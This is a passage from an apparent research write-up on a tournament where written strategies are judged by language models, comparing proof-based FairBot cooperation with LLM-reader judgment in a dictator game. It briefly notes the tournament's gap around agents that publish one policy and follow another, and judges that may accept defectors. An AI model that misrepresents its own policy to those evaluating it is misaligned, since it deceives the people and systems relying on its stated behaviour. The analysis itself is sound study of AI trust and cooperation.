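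The agreement is good, but models trained on similar texts may share the same mistakes. A single changed decision also changes the recipient's score by 3.43 points, far more than the 0.05-point gap between the top two.

Mirror's first place also depends on how it treats a copy of itself, which its text doesn't specify. Mirror shares with those who would share with it, so two copies could consistently both share or both take. Claude chose sharing, on the grounds that reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat are cooperative in nature. If Claude had chosen taking, Universalizability would also have stopped sharing with Mirror, because its decision depends on how Mirror's copies would treat each other. With the other decisions unchanged, Mirror would have scored 53.54 and finished fifth.

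None of the nine documents is written to mislead the judge, and in this game a strategy always does what its text implies. The tournament therefore doesn't test what happens when an agent publishes one policy and follows another. It is also the work of a single author and has not been peer reviewed.

### Judged by proof or by a reader

FairBot errs only by rejecting cooperators, whereas Glass's judge, a language model, may also accept defectors. In the dictator game, a strategy loses 3.43 points if someone wrongly takes from it and only 0.68 if it wrongly shares. A strategy's author should therefore worry more about how others will read it than about how well it reads others.

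Unlike the copy-matching program, however, a reader can disregard differences in wording. When nearly every name in the code changed, o4-mini's accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points. A reader can also apply conditions such as "kind" or "overly generous", which would be very hard to state in a form that allows proof. Because such conditions leave room for judgment, a promise that depends on them is credible only to the extent that its interpreters agree on what it means. The disputed decisions in Glass's tournament involved conditions of this kind.

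The two methods also differ when each player's choice depends on the other's. Löb's theorem guarantees that two FairBots cooperate, but the outcome between two Mirrors depends on what the judge thinks their author meant. A judge with a more pessimistic view of human nature could decide that the Mirrors take from each other, and the text would support that reading too.

Neither method works on every program. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can always determine a program's behaviour from its code. An author who wants trust therefore has to write a program that others can analyse. One comment on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* proposed giving each program a sealed copy of its opponent, together with machine-checked statements from the organisers about the opponent's behaviour. An unreadable program could then still be credible, as long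 as its author could prove the relevant claims about its behaviour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether code written by language models could meet that standard.
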